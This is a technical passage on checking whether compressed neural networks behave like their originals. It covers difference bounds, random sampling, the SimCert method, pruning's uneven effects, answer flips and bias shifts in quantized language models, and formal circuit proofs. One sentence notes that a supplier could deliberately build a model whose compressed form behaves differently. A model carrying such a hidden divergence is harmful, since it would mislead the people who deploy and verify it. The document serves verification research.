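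For a medical device that runs the compressed network f′, the most useful result is a proof that f′ is correct whenever the original network f is. For quantized networks on MNIST, Baninajjar and colleagues could more often prove the reverse, that f is correct whenever f′ is. Distilled networks did better in the useful direction, especially when distilled at a higher temperature, a setting that makes the teacher's output probabilities more even. The test depends on the scale of the output scores, so this may partly reflect larger scores in the distilled networks.

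Difference bounds also add up over several rounds of compression. If pruning changes the output by at most 0.3 in a region and quantizing the pruned network changes it by at most 0.1 in the same region, the final network differs from the original by at most 0.4 there. A proof that the original stays below 1.6 in that region then shows that the quantized network stays below 2.0.

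## Judging evidence of similarity that does not cover every input

Most compressed networks have no proved difference bound. Their makers usually report test results instead, such as unchanged accuracy or frequent agreement with the original. The table ranks the common kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, with a difference bound in the last row for comparison.

| Evidence | What follows about the two networks |
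|---|---|
| Equal accuracy on a test set | They make about equally many mistakes on such inputs, perhaps on different ones |
| A high agreement rate or a small average difference on a test set | They usually behave alike on such inputs |
| No disagreement in n random draws | With 95% confidence, they disagree on at most about 3/n of inputs from the same distribution |
| A proof that a stated share of a region agrees within ε | They agree within ε on at least that share |
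| A proved difference bound | They agree within the bound on every input in the region |

### Accuracy and agreement

Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of a test set may agree on every input, or they may disagree on up to 20% of the set if they never err on the same input. Two classifiers with accuracy a agree on at least a fraction 2a − 1 of the test inputs. Accuracy alone gives no tighter bound, and it does not determine whether they agree on any particular input.

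An agreement rate is more informative because it compares the two networks input by input. But two competent classifiers agree on most easy inputs even if neither has copied the other. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues controlled for this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). They distilled a teacher made of five image classifiers into a single student, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their best student chose the teacher's class on 86% of test images. They also trained students to imitate a different teacher. In many cases, these students agreed with the first teacher nearly as often, which means that much of the agreement came from general competence.

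Stanton and colleagues also found disagreement when the student was large enough to match its teacher perfectly. In this experiment, the two networks had the same architecture, but the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the training data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement came close to 100% only when the student's weights started more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's, so training reached the matching solution only when it started nearby.

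*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100%, although students closer to their teacher gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation in language models between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher, so good performance is poor evidence that a student has copied its teacher.

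A small average difference can also occur when two networks differ greatly on a few inputs. The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) differs from its pruned copy by only 0.025 on average between 0 and 1, but by 0.5 at x = 1. The average does limit how common large differences can be. If the average size of the difference is m, the difference can exceed ε on at most a share m/ε of the inputs, since otherwise those inputs alone would push the average above m. Here, the bound means that the outputs differ by more than 0.1 on at most 25% of inputs, and the actual share is 8%.

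### What random sampling can establish

Suppose two networks disagree on a share p of all inputs. The chance that n independent random draws all miss those inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If 3,000 draws show no disagreement, a team can say with 95% confidence that the networks disagree on at most about 0.1% of inputs. This limit is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million draws.

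Sampling works for networks of any size, including those that no verifier can handle, and each sampled input requires only one run of each network. But the inputs must be new. If the team also used them to decide which neurons to prune, the calculation no longer applies.

The result also limits how often the networks disagree, and its usefulness depends on how often the deployed network runs. If a car controller makes 100 decisions a second and its inputs follow the sampled distribution, a disagreement rate of 0.1% could mean one disagreement every ten seconds on average. The rate could be much higher on a road unlike those in the sample.

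An attacker can choose inputs that random testing is unlikely to find. Suppose two networks disagree only when ten particular pixels are all in the brightest tenth of their range. If each pixel's brightness is independent and uniformly distributed, this happens once in ten billion draws on average, so three million random tests have a 0.03% chance of finding it. An attacker who knows about the ten pixels can set them to those values directly.

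### Certifying a share of the region

*SimCert* uses a proof instead of sampling to certify that the outputs of f and f′ differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the volume of an input region. With γ = 0.9999, the outputs may differ by any amount on up to one ten-thousandth of that volume.

Such a certificate transfers a proof from one network to the other for only some of the inputs. In the two-neuron example, the networks agree within 0.1 for every x up to 0.92. Since f′ never exceeds 1, f never exceeds 1.1 on at least 92% of the range. The certificate gives no limit for the other 8%, where f reaches 1.5.

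Like NeuroDiff, SimCert starts with differential verification to find two linear functions of the input that always enclose the difference. Dummy neurons again stand in for any that pruning removed. SimCert assumes that the remaining weights have not changed, so a network retrained after pruning would need a fuller calculation. SimCert then calculates an upper limit on how often the two linear functions leave the range from −ε to ε when the inputs vary randomly and independently.

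The paper gives an example with one input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.5. The difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. An earlier framework called PROVEN uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays from its average, based only on the width of its range. The lower function has an average of −0.45 and a range 0.18 wide, and it must fall by 0.05 to reach −0.5. Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of this at no more than

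exp(−2 × 0.05² / 0.18²) ≈ 0.857.

The same formula gives 0.004 for the upper function. Subtracting both from 1 leaves a certified share of 0.139.

SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes account of the variance, a measure of how far values typically lie from the average. The lower function has a variance of 0.0027 and never strays more than 0.09 from its average, so the limit becomes

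exp(−0.05² / (2 × 0.0027 + ⅔ × 0.09 × 0.05)) ≈ 0.743.

The upper function contributes 0.021, and the certified share rises to 0.236.

Both results are correct, but the one from direct calculation is much stronger. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, so it causes no failures. The lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is above about −0.556, which holds for 77.8% of the range. Bernstein's inequality therefore certifies less than a third of what can be proved from the same linear functions. Direct calculation takes a line of algebra with one input, but there is no such simple formula for thousands of inputs, which is the reason to use an inequality.

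The linear functions also show that the difference lies between −0.54 and 0.43 for every x, so a team that could accept ε = 0.54 would have a bound for the whole region. A team can check whether the certificate covers a particular input by evaluating both functions there and seeing whether the values lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A team that receives only the certified share cannot derive the bound or check individual inputs.

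### SimCert's experiments

On the 45 ACAS Xu networks, SimCert gave tighter bounds on the share of agreeing inputs than Hoeffding's inequality did, especially for small values of ε. The tests on two MNIST networks with layers of 1,024 neurons let 15 pixels of an image vary. At γ = 99.99%, SimCert certified changes of up to 0.032 per pixel on the smaller network, compared with 0.021 using Hoeffding's inequality. For the larger network, the figures were 0.017 and 0.012.

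The CIFAR-10 experiment also included a worst-case bound from NeuroDiff. The network had five layers of 2,048 neurons, and 30 randomly chosen pixels could vary. The last two columns give the largest certified change per pixel.

| Share pruned | ε | Every input | 99.99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 |

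Excluding one input in ten thousand from the guarantee increased the certified change by 8.7% to 20%. (The paper's discussion gives 15.7% as the smallest gain, but its results contradict this.) That is a modest gain for losing a guarantee that covers every input. The pruning was light, and the experiments do not show whether the gain would be larger for a network that had lost half its neurons.

### Is worst-case proof too strict?

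SimCert argues that demanding agreement on every input is often excessive. A worst-case proof fails if the networks' outputs differ by more than ε on even one input, so a team might discard an efficient network because of a negligible risk. Designers also tend to promise that a system works with high probability rather than always. Finally, a failed proof doesn't distinguish a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%.

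Certifying a share of the inputs is useful when a worst-case proof has failed, but whether the remaining risk is negligible depends on how the inputs arise. The uncovered share may be close to the real chance of a deviation if random sensor noise produces the inputs, but not if an attacker chooses them. A linear function on a box-shaped region reaches its maximum at a corner, where every pixel takes an extreme value. If 30 pixels vary independently and uniformly, the chance that all of them fall in the tenth of their range nearest a given corner is 10⁻³⁰. SimCert can certify larger regions partly because its guarantee need not cover such corners, but an attacker is likely to search there.

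The volume of an input region is also a poor measure of its importance. Dangerous encounters fill a small part of the ACAS Xu input space, but the system exists to handle them, and a certificate for 99.99% of the space could leave out many of them. Certifying the dangerous part separately would help, and that part is important enough to justify the extra effort of a worst-case bound.

### Pruning affects some inputs more than others

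There is also evidence that compression changes behaviour mainly on unusual inputs. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, pruning half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but for 170 classes the change differed significantly from the average. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy to 72.60% and raised the number of such classes to 637.

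Hooker and colleagues tested each class at the 5% significance level, so about 50 of the 1,000 would appear significant by chance alone. The 58 classes they found after rounding to 16 bits are therefore weak evidence of any effect. The counts of 170 and 637 are much too high to be due to chance.

They also looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. At 90% pruning, these made up about a tenth of the ImageNet test set. The images were hard even without pruning. An unpruned network classified only 40% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. In a study with 85 people, 44% of these images required fine distinctions, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. A fifth had a wrong or inadequate label, so some of the disagreements are harmless. The rest suggest that pruning first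 reduces accuracy on rare and difficult cases, which are few in a random sample.

### Compressed language models

Current verifiers are far from able to handle large language models, so claims about compressed versions of these models rest on tests. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared several models with quantized versions on seven benchmarks. The quantized versions' accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the originals', but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

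Dutta and colleagues explain that the gains and losses balance because wrong answers change more often than right ones, as the model usually prefers them by a smaller margin. This offsets the fact that, on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer corrects it only a third of the time. With one 4-bit method, a 70-billion-parameter model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. If 5% of the right answers change, it loses 30. If 15% of the wrong answers change and half of those become right, it gains 30. Accuracy stays the same, although 60 answers have flipped between right and wrong.

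Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, can similarly hide changes, because a lower probability for one word can offset a higher probability for another. Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting flips and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. The divergence is never negative, so changes cannot cancel, but it is still an average, and a rare large change may barely affect it.

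Flips also occur outside benchmarks. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) tested compressed models on tasks from a web-hosting company. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which has many parallel subnetworks called experts and uses only a few for each word. Pruning a quarter of the experts lowered the model's pass rate at assigning products to store categories by just 1.0 percentage point, because 4.8% of cases went from pass to fail and 3.8% went from fail to pass. However, the pruned model chose the same category as before in only 78.0% of cases, so at least 13% of the answers changed without affecting whether they passed. Users could notice these changes even though the pass rate does not reflect them.

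The same pruned model became much worse at writing short descriptions of web domains in languages other than English. Its pass rate in those languages fell from 92.6% to 76.6%, while its English pass rate rose slightly, from 98.2% to 99.4%. A common fault was copying an English opening phrase from the prompt and then continuing in the requested language. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between languages after pruning half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

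Wen and colleagues also show that a test's format can hide damage from pruning. They selected questions that the original model could answer both directly and from a list of options. After pruning, the model could still pick the right option but could no longer produce the answer itself for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. A multiple-choice benchmark would count these as successes. The answer had usually slipped only a few places in the model's ranking.

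Quantization can redistribute a model's social bias without changing its overall bias score. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared 50 quantized models with their originals. On one dataset, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even though the aggregate score did not change significantly. An automated classifier judged those responses and may have made mistakes, but 13% to 14% of responses also changed on two datasets with fixed answer options. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6% for some social groups and improved by as much as 14.1% for others. Responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change when the original model was uncertain as when it was confident.

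The direction of such changes is hard to predict. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) reports that one 4-bit method raised the rate of biased responses by 3.2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and lowered it by 1.8 points in an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family. In *ACE-Compression* (2026), the same method was nearly lossless for one model and visibly harmed another's ability to follow instructions. A team should therefore test the model it plans to deploy, even if the compression method has worked well on other models.

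Even very mild compression changes some of a model's outputs. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 5.7 bits per weight. Given the same preceding text, its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) differed from the original model's at 124 of 6,531 positions (1.9%). If such changes occurred independently, a 100-token answer would have about a 15% chance of staying the same. Many of the changes may be harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym.

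All of these changes were accidental, but a supplier could also deliberately make a model whose compressed form behaves differently from the original.

### Proofs about parts of a larger network

Researchers who study how networks work internally often extract a small part that seems to produce a particular behaviour. Some have recently begun to prove that their explanations are correct.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses an explanation of a model to shorten a proof about its accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the model's weights and the explanation and calculates a lower bound on the model's performance. A more faithful explanation gives a higher bound and a shorter proof. The bound holds for the full model, but it covers average accuracy, not any single input. The experiments used transformers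 with one attention layer, trained to find the largest number in a list. Small errors that the explanation did not account for added up and loosened the bounds, which the paper identifies as a key obstacle.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something closer to a difference bound. They look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives nearly the same output as the whole when everything outside it is fixed at a value such as zero. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and considers removing one component at a time. It joins the full network and the reduced one into a product network, then uses α,β-CROWN to try to prove that their outputs stay within a chosen distance of each other throughout a region. It removes the component only if the proof succeeds.

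They compared this with the usual approach, which checks the distance only on sampled inputs. A component is a neuron for MNIST and a convolutional filter for the other datasets. GTSRB contains traffic signs, and TaxiNet contains camera images for guiding an aircraft along a taxiway.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time, proved |
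|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampling approach took less than a second per circuit, but on every dataset more than half of its circuits failed somewhere in the small region around the inputs. The proved circuits all held throughout that region and had only a few more components. This is unusually direct evidence that agreement on samples can be badly misleading.

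Whether a circuit matches the network also depends on the values at which the components outside it are fixed. In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues let those components take any values that inputs in a region could produce. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by fixing the components at zero or at their average still matched the network.

A proved circuit has a proven bound on how far its outputs can differ from the full network's, so a property proved for the circuit also holds for the full network if the circuit satisfies it by a large enough margin. But every check includes the full network, so the method cannot help with a network that is too large to verify. Hadad and colleagues tested only small image networks of the kind used in verification competitions. Neither line of work has proved such a bound for a circuit in a large language model.

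### Questions to ask about a verified small network

Anyone who reports a proof about a small network should be able to answer these questions:

1. **Which file did the verifier check?** It should contain the final weights in their final number format.
2. **Does the claim concern the small network or the original?** If it concerns the original, ask for the proof that links the two, and for the region in which that link holds.
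3. **How does the difference bound compare with the margin?** For a classifier, the correct class's smallest lead must be more than twice the bound on each score.
4. **Did any part of the link come from data?** If so, ask how many inputs there were, where they came from and whether the team had already used them to choose what to remove.
5. **If the guarantee covers a share of the region, what is in the rest?** The answer should say whether an attacker could reach those inputs and whether they include the cases the system exists to handle.
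6. **How many individual answers changed?** A net change in accuracy is not enough. Ask for gains and losses separately, broken down by class, language or social group, and for tests in the form in which people will use the system.
7. **What happened to the queries that the verifier did not prove?** Counterexamples and timeouts belong in the report alongside the proofs. It should also say whether the verifier correctly rejected some properties already known to be false.
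8. **What did the compression lose?** *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation. A team that reports no losses at all may not have looked for them.
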